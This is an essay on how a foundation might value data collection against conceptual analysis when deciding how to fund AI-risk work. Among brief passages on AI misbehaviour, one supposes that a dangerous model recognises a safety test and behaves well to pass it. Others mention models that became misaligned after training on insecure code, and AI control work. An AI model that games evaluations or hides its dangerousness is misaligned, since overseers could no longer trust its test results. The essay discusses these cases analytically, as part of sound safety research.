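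Dilation can make free evidence seem worth avoiding. In Bradley and Steele's example, a bet pays 3 units if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before anyone learns which urn the coin selected, the bet has an expected value of 1 and is worth taking. Afterwards, its expected value is somewhere between −1 and 3. A cautious person might follow gamma-maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. They would then refuse the bet whichever urn was selected, and gain nothing. Knowing this in advance, they would pay up to 1 unit not to be told the urn.

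Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had already described such cases in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, argue that people who represent their uncertainty with a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict.

The committee comparison helps explain this. If a member who is sure that all the black marbles are in X could decide alone, she would want to know the urn, because she would then bet if it was X and refuse if it was Y, averaging 1.5 units instead of 1. A member who is sure of the opposite would also want to know. But both realise that once the committee knows the urn, it will refuse the bet whichever urn it is, because one of them will always expect to lose. They would pay to stop the committee from reacting to the news, although each would be glad to have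 it privately. A safety board that blocks a release whenever any member expects harm has a similar reason to avoid a test that its members would interpret in opposite ways.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. After learning the urn, a person who follows this rule may either bet or refuse, and cannot predict which they will do. To the member who thinks the black marbles are in X, learning is worth between −0.5 and 1.5 units, depending on those later choices. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant is worth slightly less than 1, which is within that range, so the rule permits either learning or paying to avoid it. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence. That is somewhat reassuring, but a rule that permits either choice gives a funder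 little help in deciding what costly information is worth.

A simpler explanation for why people hesitate to state odds is that their credences are precise but have low resilience, like the 50% credence for Askell's untested coin. Someone who refuses to give a probability of early AI may have a number in mind but expect to abandon it soon. The ordinary VOI formula and Good's theorem would then apply unchanged, and the hesitation could even be a reason to do research.

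In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that precise numbers are arbitrary because nothing in the evidence favours one over many others. He is answering a related charge, that people reject precise numbers only because committing to one makes them uncomfortable. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish discomfort with a precise credence from an imprecise credence. Suppose a funder cannot choose between A and B, and someone adds 0.1 units to A. If the funder had a precise credence at which the two were tied, the funder should now prefer A, however fragile that credence was. A funder who still cannot choose probably has an imprecise credence.

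I suspect many people would still hesitate about AI timelines if offered such a small bribe, so fragility does not explain all of their hesitation.

A funder who has to spend the money anyway can leave the philosophical question open and work out how wide a range of credences would justify the study's cost.

### Disputed models

Experts can agree on the probability of early AI and still disagree about how much they would learn from a study. Suppose two of them share the 50% credence and the payoff table. One thinks the study measures the kind of progress that matters, so it will be right 75% of the time. The other thinks it mostly measures something else and puts its accuracy at 55%. The study is worth 1.375 units to the first expert and 0.075 to the second, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

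Robust decision making is a method for choosing plans when people disagree like this. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, developed it, and Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analysts begin with a plan and look for the assumptions that would make it fail:

1. They list the options, the uncertain factors, the competing models and the measures of success.
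2. They run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without deciding how probable each combination is.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

The third step identifies the uncertainties worth reducing. Lempert and Groves (2010) applied the method to a water agency in southern California and found that its plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall declined, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency therefore had reason to monitor those conditions. Disagreements about factors that don't affect whether a plan succeeds don't need to be resolved.

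Analysts can also calculate how probable the failure conditions would have to be before another option became better. In the two-programme example, the threshold is 54% for "late", or 46% for "soon". Experts at 60% and 90% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose A. However, the method does not estimate the value of research, so it cannot show whether an expensive study of the right question is worth its cost.

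Minimax regret comes closer to putting a value on information. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it yields than the best option for that state. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who have no probabilities for the states could choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Regret if AI comes soon | Regret if AI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
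| Programme A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Programme B | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The rule favours A. If the foundation can divide its money and returns are linear, it does better still by giving about 54% to A and 46% to B, which limits its regret to about 3.2 units in either state. With linear returns, a split never has a higher expected value than giving all the money to the programme with the higher expected value.

The 75% study also has a value under this approach. If the foundation follows the result, it makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time. Its average regret is 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 units if AI comes soon and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 if it comes late. The study therefore cuts the largest average regret from 3.2 to 1.75. Calculating this reduction requires agreement that the study is right 75% of the time, but no estimate of how probable early AI is.

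Regret can also show which disputes matter to the choice. Suppose experts disagree about whether safeguards for present systems would work on more capable ones. If they would not, A would be worth only 4 units when AI comes soon, and B's regret in that state would fall from 7 to 1, so the foundation would switch from A to B if it learned that the safeguards will fail. The foundation does not need to settle whether B is worth 7 or 8 units when AI comes late, because A's largest regret would be 5 or 6, still below B's 7.

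Under minimax regret, adding an option that the foundation will not fund can change which of the other options it should choose. Suppose someone proposes a programme C, worth nothing if AI comes soon and 15 units if it comes late. The largest regrets are now 13 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C, so under the rule the foundation should switch from A to B, even though it is not going to fund C. Adding a single far-fetched scenario with enormous payoffs can have the same effect. Choosing which options and scenarios to include therefore settles much of the decision, so minimax regret is safer for finding important disputes than for ranking research.

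### Unlisted possibilities

A VOI formula sums over only the states and results that someone has listed. It therefore omits the value of discovering a missing state, and it can overvalue a study whose main effects nobody has thought of.

Every action has consequences that nobody can foresee. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple from complex cases of this ignorance. Delaying a stranger by a minute is a simple case. It might change which children people go on to have, with effects for centuries, but there is no more reason to expect those effects to be good than bad. Greaves thinks it is reasonable to treat such effects as cancelling out. Complex cases are harder because there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, safety research might prevent an accident, but it might also make AI companies complacent.

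DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the problem to possibilities that people describe too vaguely to evaluate or have not conceived of at all. He calls this unawareness. His target is impartial altruism, the attempt to choose whatever has the best consequences for everyone, however distant. He models it in four steps:

1. List the known hypotheses, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and add a catch-all for everything else.
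2. Break each hypothesis into more specific versions. In one version of the takeover, AI leaves humans nothing. In another, it leaves them 1% of the reachable universe.
3. Give each version a value, but use a set of probability distributions, because nothing settles how to weight the versions. One distribution might give them 80% and 20%, and another 20% and 80%.
4. Calculate the expected value under each distribution. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them.

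DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, the study of keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they have aims their developers did not intend. He assumes such work could change the probability of a lasting AI takeover by −2 to +1 percentage points, and the probability of a lasting future under benevolent humans by −0.5 to +1. The work might backfire by speeding up AI development or by drawing people away from better projects. Even if we count only the benevolent future, the work could do harm or good.

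DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up, and that their arbitrariness is the point. But a range that includes zero will always produce this conclusion, so the argument depends on whether the range has to be that wide. He quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work against AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. He thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

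One objection is that unknown effects should cancel out, because nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consideration should also change what people expect from those still undiscovered, and that there is no reason the effects should still cancel exactly. The considerations people notice are also a biased sample, since they depend on people's interests and whom they talk to.

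DiGiovanni also considers an objection he attributes to Richard Ngo, that people face unforeseen possibilities in ordinary decisions too, and are not clueless there. He answers that a comparison becomes impossible only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in a vague picture. In familiar problems, people understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success. This seems right for the extremes. A laboratory choosing between two tests for next month's release knows a good deal about the mechanisms involved, while a foundation trying to improve the next million years knows very little. But many decisions about AI lie between these two.

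Research can therefore have a determinate expected value for a limited decision even if its total value is indeterminate. The laboratory can estimate how many harmful releases each test would prevent over the next year. If it also counts every effect on the distant future, the tests are subject to the same doubts as any other action, because their findings might speed up AI development or give false reassurance. Doing more research first does not remove the problem of unawareness, since research has unforeseen effects too.

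A funder can still make a rough allowance for discoveries. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 5% chance that the timelines study will lead someone to a new programme worth 12 units in either state. At a 50% credence in "soon", this adds about 0.05 × (12 − 7.375) = 0.23 units to the study's value. The foundation would have to base the 5% on how often similar studies have led to new ideas, and AI research may not resemble those cases. DiGiovanni suggests studying forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations (ideas or facts that would overturn a plan, not merely adjust it) at different rates, to see which methods stay reliable as such discoveries become more common. People can also discover crucial considerations by reasoning, without new data.

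### Writing catastrophes and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the number of unimagined disasters. It divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, which moves events out of the unimagined group. Insurance underwriters would then estimate each scenario's probability and losses. Decision-makers would combine the estimates, and the teams would repeat the process.

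They model this on an exercise that American insurers already carry out under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. A light wind carries the caesium north-east across the city. Each insurer has to estimate what it would owe for property damage, lost business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but the detail lets insurers estimate the losses.

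Carpenter and colleagues argue that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. Research in psychology supports this. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it, although adding details can't make a story more probable. Writers who have just spent a month on a scenario are therefore poorly placed to estimate its probability. Writers who had to estimate the probability of every idea might also discard the strange ones too early.

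Suppose that, in the two-programme example, the writers describe a new scenario in which programme A loses 20 units because its safeguards lead laboratories to release dangerous systems early. Programme B is still worth its usual 5.5 units. If the credence in "soon" is 50% outside this scenario, A and B are equally good when the scenario's probability is 0.5/26, or about 1.9%. The underwriters would only have to judge whether the probability was above or below 1.9%, and a study that could help them judge might now be worth paying for.

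Underwriters may still be unable to price AI scenarios well. They know what TNT does to buildings and what offices in Atlanta are worth, but they have no comparable knowledge of an AI system that escapes human control. Carpenter's group find that, under reasonable assumptions about costs, their process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. But this result comes from a mathematical model and does not establish that underwriters could price real AI scenarios well. Writing a new scenario is useful even if the pricing fails, because a funder can look for a programme that does tolerably well in it.

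### Losses without a finite average

An underwriter also has to decide how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases. In the simplest version of Carpenter and colleagues' starting model, catastrophes occur at a steady average rate and loss sizes follow an exponential distribution. Very large losses are then so improbable that they add almost nothing to the average loss. If losses are heavy-tailed, the probability falls much more slowly with size, and in some cases the average loss is infinite.

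Suppose every loss is at least 1 unit and the probability of a loss greater than L is 1/L². Losses between 1 and 10 units contribute 1.8 to the average, those between 10 and 100 contribute 0.18, and those between 100 and 1,000 contribute 0.018. Continuing through all the larger bands gives an average of 2. If the probability is 1/L instead, each band contributes about 2.3, and because there are infinitely many bands, the average is infinite.

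The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change might pose a problem of this kind. His argument, which economists call the dismal theorem, goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes might vary, so people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
2. Uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more probable than they would be if people knew it. Even if the true distribution has thin tails, the forecast has heavy ones.
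3. As people get poorer, losing another dollar hurts them more, and Weitzman assumed that this harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. The expected benefit of guaranteeing a little extra consumption in the future is then infinite.

More data would not remove the problem, because any finite number of observations leaves some uncertainty about the spread. If the expected values with and without the data are both infinitely negative, VOI is undefined, because it is the difference between them.

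William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem depends on the third step. If there is any limit to how bad an outcome can be, the expected loss is finite. Without a limit, society should be willing to give up almost everything to reduce even a tiny chance of extinction, and people do not behave that way. Robert Pindyck added that once the harm has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. Nordhaus also pointed out that societies can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens, but this would be less reassuring if humanity permanently lost control of AI.

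A limit on losses makes the average finite, but not easy to estimate. In the 1/L example, the average loss is about 15 units with a limit of a million and about 29 with a limit of a trillion. If the probability fell only as 1/√L, the same change in the limit would raise the average from about 2,000 to 2 million.

For human extinction, the limit depends on how many future people would otherwise have lived. In the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) cites estimates by Greaves and MacAskill of 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth anywhere from a million to ten quadrillion lives. Kruus doubts that anyone can know whether those lives would be good on balance, and notes that in Philip Tetlock's research the accuracy of expert political forecasts declined towards chance five years out. Kruus finds that,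 if people are completely ignorant about the net value of the distant future, reducing extinction risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

Barrett's method avoids part of this problem for a funder with a fixed budget for AI risk. The value of survival cancels out when the funder compares projects, so their ranking is the same whether 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives are at stake. The ranking does assume that survival is good on balance. If it were bad, the project that reduced the risk most would do the most harm.

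## What further thinking is worth when no new data arrive

The foundation might change its mind about programmes A and B without learning anything new about the world. If an accountant rechecked the table and noticed that programme A's figures count one benefit twice, the foundation might then prefer B. Most people would say the recheck was worth something, but its value is zero under the standard theory of rational credence.

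That theory requires a rational agent to be certain of every logical truth, and so to know every consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Here, the result k in the EVSI formula would be the outcome of the accountant's check. A logically omniscient agent already gives the right outcome a probability of one, so the check cannot change its choice. Real people have logical uncertainty, meaning they are unsure what follows from what they already know or assume.

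The requirement comes from an argument about betting. Suppose Ana has a credence of 90% in a theorem that is in fact true. She should be happy to accept $91 for a ticket that pays the buyer $100 if the theorem is true. She is then bound to lose $9, and theorists commonly consider credences irrational if they lead to a guaranteed loss.

In 1967 Leonard Savage pointed out that, to comply with the theory of personal probability, someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He suspected that a theory which allowed for the cost of thinking would run into paradox. Hacking (2012), *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, opens with this puzzle. It reprints the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage.

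### Credences that change through reasoning

I. J. Good, who proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice, also described credences that change through reasoning alone. His example was chess, where the rules and the position already settle whether White can force a win. An omniscient player would be certain either way, but a human player may reasonably put White's chances at 60%, study the board for ten minutes and end up at 85%. Good called such probabilities "dynamic". He accepted that they may contradict each other for a while, provided that people correct the contradictions they notice.

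Hacking fixed this by changing what counts as possible. A possibility stays open to a person until they rule it out by observation or reasoning, and their credences only have to be consistent across the possibilities still open. Ana has not worked through the proof, so for her the theorem might still be false, in which case she would keep the $91. Only someone who knows the proof can see that she is certain to lose. Once she works through it herself, a credence of 90% would be irrational.

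On this account, Good's theorem applies to thinking as well as to gathering evidence, and the only reason not to think is the time and other resources it takes. Suppose someone offers $100 for naming the thousandth decimal digit of π. A guess is worth $10 on average and the right answer is worth $100, so the calculation is worth up to $90. That would justify running a computer program for a second, but not weeks of arithmetic by hand.

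The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this comparison into a rule for programs in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). Let a be the option that looks best now and a′ the option that will look best after some further computation. Then:

Value of computation = E[U(a′) − U(a)] − cost of delay

E is the average over the possible results of the computation, and U is the value of an option as estimated after it. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 20% chance that the accountant will find the double counting. Programme A would be worth 4 units if the accountant finds it and 6.5 if not, which averages to the present estimate of 6. If the accountant finds the mistake, the foundation switches to B at 5.5 units and gains 1.5, so the check is worth 20% of 1.5, or 0.3 units, before accounting for delay. If each week of waiting reduces that value by 0.1 units, the net value is 0.1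 for a two-week check and −0.1 for a four-week check.

A game-playing program can't examine every line of play, so Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello examined a position further only when doing so seemed likely to improve its choice of move enough to justify the time.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard for the credence Ana should have in a theorem that nobody has proved, a question that Hacking's account and the value of computation leave open. The standard is defined using an imaginary market in tickets that each pay $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true. A program sets the prices every day, and these prices are its credences. A separate process slowly proves theorems, while traders, which are simple programs, look for patterns that the prices don't reflect. The prices meet the standard if no trader that runs reasonably fast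 can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

Garrabrant's group proved that a program can meet this standard. If no quick method predicts the distant digits of π, the program's credence that any one of them is a 7 settles near 10% before it has calculated that digit. The guarantees apply only in the long run, and the program is far too slow to use and offers no way to choose which questions to think about. The proof shows that logical uncertainty can follow exact rules, but it does not help a funder decide how much thinking to pay for.

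### Four products of conceptual analysis

The accountant corrected an inference. Conceptual analysis can also produce a clearer question, a new option or a new hypothesis, any of which may be worth more than finding an arithmetic mistake.

Suppose the foundation's 50% credence that advanced AI comes "soon" refers to systems that can do most office work. After more thought, the staff realise that the payoffs in their table depend on more capable systems that can carry out AI research unaided. Their credence that those will come soon is 30%, so A is worth 4.4 units and B 6.5. Clarifying the question leads the foundation to choose B over A, a gain of 2.1 units. It can also make data more useful, since the timelines study is worth far more if it covers the systems that the payoffs depend on. If a clearer question lets the researchers redesign the study, some of the study's value comes from the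 earlier thinking.

A new option can be worth more than perfect information about the old ones. Suppose someone thinks of a new programme, D, which pays experienced researchers to work on safeguards for present systems while training newcomers.

| | AI comes soon | AI comes late | Average at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Programme B | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Better of A and B, with perfect information | 10 | 8 | 9 |
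| Programme D | 11 | 9 | 10 |

Perfect information about AI timelines would raise the foundation's average from 6 to 9, so its EVPI is 3 units. Thinking of D raises the average to 10, even though the foundation learns nothing about when AI will come. This gain of 4 can exceed the EVPI because the EVPI is an upper limit only while the list of options is fixed, and D was not on the list. Adding D reduces the EVPI of the timelines question to zero, because D is the best choice in both columns, so a new idea can make a planned study pointless.

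The comparison is fair only if it includes the chance that thinking produces nothing. If a month of thought produces something like D with probability p, it is worth about 4p units. For the same resources, it beats the 75% timelines study if p is above 34%. Nobody has a good way to estimate p for a given month and group of thinkers, and this is the main weakness of calculations that favour conceptual work.

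A new hypothesis adds a column to the table. Suppose someone suggests that AI might come soon but in secret government projects, where outside safeguards are useless. In that case, A would be worth nothing and B would be worth 5 units. If the foundation gives this hypothesis a 20% chance and lowers the other two to 40% each, A is worth 4.8 units and B 5.4, so the foundation should switch to B. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent could list the possibilities in advance. The foundation can't work out the value of the hypothesis until someone has thought of it.

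### Crucial considerations

Sometimes the most valuable finding is a reason to think a plan does harm. Suppose careful thought has a 5% chance of showing that programme A is worth −6 units. The foundation would then switch to B and be 11.5 units better off than if it had funded A, so the thinking is worth 5% of that, or 0.575 units. That is nearly twice the value of the accountant's check, although the accountant is four times as likely to find something.

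Further thinking can reveal what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a crucial consideration, one that would overturn a conclusion about what to do. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* gives an example. If humanity could one day settle other galaxies, every year of delay means an enormous number of possible lives are never lived, which seems to be a reason to speed up technology. But a civilisation that survives could last for billions of years. Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants to maximise total well-being, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Anyone who accepts both arguments should care far more about safety than about speed, which may mean slowing down dangerous technologies.

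The second conclusion reversed the first without any new observation. The example also gives cause for worry about such reasoning, because someone who stopped after the first argument might have done more harm than someone who never started. Another consideration could reverse the second conclusion too.

Bostrom thought that analysis of the overall situation was especially valuable for AI because, as he wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014), "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign".

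One way to look for crucial considerations is to list the questions that might lead to them. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists* does this for people who give priority to improving the long-term future. It divides large questions into smaller ones. Under "How hard is AI safety?", for example, one question is how strongly the failure to solve the problem so far suggests that it is hard. The list omits questions on which everyone in its intended audience agrees, and includes those that explain why people choose different strategies and those that some people seem not to have noticed.

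The list also includes the question of how often people have discovered new risks and interventions, and whether that rate is changing. A good answer would give the foundation a starting estimate of p. That answer would have to come from historical data, so collecting data could help a funder decide how much conceptual analysis to pay for.

### When strategy research should come first

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson offer a rule for ordering research in *A case for strategy research*. Their subject is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. They arrange research by how directly it guides action:

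1. Values research asks what to aim for.
2. Strategy research asks how best to achieve a high-level goal, such as how to divide money between AI and pandemics.
3. Tactics research asks how to carry out one part of the plan, such as how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI.

Research about what the world is like can inform any of these levels, so strategy research is not the same as conceptual analysis. An estimate of when AI will arrive, for example, may rest on a lot of data. But in a young field, much of the early work is separating tangled problems and defining terms.

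Rozendal and colleagues think strategy research should come before narrower work when people know roughly what they want, further reflection is unlikely to change that goal much, and they still don't know which actions would help or do harm. If the goal is in doubt, values research should come first. Once the strategy is reasonably clear, tactics research and action become more valuable.

They expect the total value of work at each level to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the concepts are muddled and the level above is unsettled. It speeds up as answers lead to better questions, then slows again when the remaining questions are too hard or need information that nobody has. Their rule of thumb is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". The rule is for deciding where to spend the next dollar or hour, and they would still keep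 some people working at every level.

Part of their case is that acting while confused can do lasting damage. A campaigner who approaches the wrong officials, or the right ones badly, may make a government less willing to take the risk seriously. A mistaken strategy paper does less direct harm, because other people have time to find the mistake before anyone acts on it. But they accept that if a catastrophe may come soon, acting on the current best guess may be better than building a plan from the top down.

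The S-curve is plausible, but the article offers no measurements to support it. Its authors were also writing partly to make the case for Convergence, the strategy-research organisation where Rozendal was a research assistant. One reader replied that this type of research had nearly exhausted the crucial considerations it could reliably find, though many more probably existed. That would put the field near the top of the S-curve, whereas the authors put it near the bottom. David Kristoffersson, a co-author, conceded that strategy research isn't useful without any tactics or data, but he thought a small amount of both could support a lot of it.

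### How easily people can check the output

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts it into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first kind aims to improve a number. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic scored methods for reducing deception and other failures by how much of the gap to perfect performance each one closed. In the second kind, which Carlsmith calls "normal science", researchers have to interpret results but can test their interpretations with more experiments or check them with mathematics. The third kind is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

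Most of what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research resembles normal science. In one of his examples, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Anyone who doubts an explanation of this result can vary the training and test the models again. His examples of conceptual research include early proposals for supervising AI systems by having them debate each other, attempts to define agency, and Bostrom's original case for worrying about alignment.

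Carlsmith's boundary between conceptual and other research differs from the one between conceptual analysis and data collection. A mathematical proof needs no observations, so it is conceptual analysis, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because other mathematicians can check it. He would also exclude Einstein's theory of relativity, because physicists could test its predictions. An idea can also change category over time. Early arguments about deceptive AI were conceptual when no system existed to test them on, but researchers have since run experiments on some of them.

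Carlsmith is much more optimistic about evaluating empirical work. Biologists and physicists agree on a large body of results, while philosophers, futurists and political theorists still disagree about basic questions. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. But he does not think argument is worthless, because philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as a strong objection or a novel argument, even when they disagree about the conclusion.

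In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The reader had found very different published figures for how quickly cells reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and someone has to decide what each experiment measured. Carlsmith accepts that experimenters must interpret their results, but points out that competing interpretations often make different predictions. Predictions about what a superintelligent system would do can't be checked in the same way if no comparable system exists.

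The lack of an outside check matters because people can overrate an argument. Suppose the foundation treats a long essay on AI timelines as if it were the 75% study, and funds whichever programme the essay favours. If the essay's conclusion has a 75% chance of being right, the foundation averages 7.375 units. If the chance is only 50%, it averages 5.75, less than the 6 units it would get by ignoring the essay and funding A. The foundation might estimate a forecasting method's accuracy from its past results, but it has no such record for an essay on an unprecedented event.

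Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after both new data, from Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment, and a new idea, Einstein's 1905 theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on such slow correction, because a laboratory that wrongly judges an advanced system safe might cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the error.

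Some checks are still possible. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measuring whether people who miss them at first can find them with help from AI systems, which would produce data about how well people reason. Reviewers could also practise on forecasts of past events they have not heard about. Some conceptual products are also easier to judge than others. A second accountant can confirm the double counting, and a foundation can try programme D on a small scale, but neither kind of check is possible for a claim that D would do harm in a million years.

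### Long arguments

Many conceptual arguments about AI risk have several steps, each of which may be wrong. Suppose an argument has five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, and it works only if all five are right. If the steps are independent, meaning that learning whether one is right doesn't change the probability of the others, the argument has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of working. A reader who found every step convincing could easily be far more confident than that.

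The answer depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. If all five rest on a single assumption that is 80% likely, and all hold whenever it does, the argument has an 80% chance of working. If each step instead fails in a different fifth of the possible cases, the argument never works. Multiplying is correct if each figure is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones are right, but people often estimate the steps separately and multiply anyway.

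The conclusion can be true even if the argument fails, so its probability can be higher than the argument's 33% chance of working. If the conclusion has a 20% chance of being true when the argument fails, its total probability is about 46%. A second, independent five-step argument for the same conclusion would raise the chance that at least one works from 33% to 55%.

Separate arguments are often less independent than they look. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research findings share assumptions and methods, and that the people who produce them share biases. If assessors treat related findings as independent, their safety assessment can be badly overconfident even if every finding in it is correct.

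Even a shaky argument can change a decision. When the foundation considered the scenario in which programme A led laboratories to release dangerous systems early, a probability of only 1.9% was enough to justify abandoning A. A five-step argument with a 33% chance of working would easily exceed that threshold, even if it were the foundation's only reason for believing in the scenario. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps does more to weaken the case for plans that need the conclusion to be probable. It also helps the foundation choose which step to check first. Confirming any one of the five would raise the chance that the argument works only to 41%, while refuting it would reduce the chance to zero, so the foundation should start with a step that is easy to test and might well fail.

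### How long to think

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. The foundation could ask how long to spend on that decision, then how long to spend answering that question, and so on without end. This regress may be the sort of paradox Savage had in mind.

In practice, a rough rule for when to stop is usually good enough. Suppose a first week of reviewing programme A is worth 0.2 units, a second adds 0.1 and a third adds 0.05, while each week of delay loses 0.08. The net value is 0.12 units after one week, 0.14 after two and 0.11 after three. Two weeks is best, but a foundation that stops a week early or late loses at most 0.03 units. It should therefore put very little effort into finding the ideal stopping point, and even less into deciding how much effort to put in. Russell and Wefald made a similar compromise in their programs, which estimated the value of the next step with a quick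 approximation and did not look for the best possible plan for thinking.

Valuing further thinking one step at a time can lead a funder to reject work that is worthwhile as a whole. Suppose an argument takes five weeks to complete, changes nothing until the last week, and is then worth 1 unit. Allowing for the delay, the whole argument is worth 0.6 units at the start, but a foundation that judged each week separately would never begin, because the first week produces nothing. Work that might uncover a crucial consideration often yields nothing until the end. A funder can handle this by paying for a fixed block of several weeks or months and deciding in advance what would justify another.

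## Which AI-risk questions data could settle and which need conceptual work

A funder deciding between more thinking and more data can first ask whether informed people who disagree about the question would accept the same observation as settling it.

Suppose two biosecurity researchers disagree about whether a chatbot would greatly help an untrained person in a laboratory. One thinks this is 30% likely and the other 90%. They agree that a planned trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the chatbot does help that much, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A positive result would raise their estimates to 77% and 99%. A negative result would lower them to 9% and 67%, and a second negative result to 2% and 31%. Enough results will bring their estimates together, despite the initial gap, because they agree on how likely each result is in either case.

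Suppose two reviewers are judging whether a model is dangerous, and both initially put the probability at 50%. The model then passes a safety test. The first reviewer thinks 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones would pass. The second thinks a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well, so it would pass 90% of the time, while a safe model would sometimes make mistakes and pass 80% of the time. After the pass, the first reviewer's credence that the model is dangerous falls to 18% and the second's rises to 53%. If the model passes ten more times and they treat each pass as independent evidence, the first will be almost certain that it is safe and the second nearly 80% confident that it is dangerous. More data like this would widen their disagreement, so they would do better to argue about what a pass means.

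A question that passes this test is worth studying only if its answer could change a decision. People can also agree on a measure that turns out to be bad. A question that fails the test as a whole often has parts that pass.

### Splitting a question until data can answer part of it

AI Impacts, a research organisation that collects evidence about the future of AI, looks for those parts systematically. Katja Grace, who then led it, described the method to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *How well can we actually predict the future?* Her team starts with a large question, such as when advanced AI will arrive, and lists the ways anyone might get evidence about it. They keep splitting these into smaller questions until they reach projects that someone can carry out, such as one colleague's work at the time on how smart pigeons are. They choose among the projects by how much an answer might change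 their view of the large question and how well placed they are to find it.

The best-known example begins with a dispute about whether AI will improve steadily or make a sudden jump. A jump would leave little time to react, so the answer affects how much a funder should spend on preparing in advance. The question splits roughly like this:

1. Will AI capabilities jump at around the human level?
2. How often do technologies of any kind make jumps?
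3. Which famous inventions were jumps, and on what measure?
4. How much cotton could one person clean in a day just before Eli Whitney invented his cotton gin in 1793?

People with opposite views on the first question can accept the same answer to the last. Grace made this point to Filan in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. She thinks projects are better when they add something empirical, because readers who would not trust her overall judgement can still take a new fact about cotton gins and weigh it for themselves.

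To compare inventions, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the organisation updated until 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came:

Years early = (new value − previous value) / past yearly progress − years since the previous value

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, it puts a measure ahead of its trend. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it covers at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation.

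| Development | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 |
| Penicillin | Deaths from syphilis in the United States | No jump above 10 |
| AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system | Share of images labelled wrongly | No jump above 10 |

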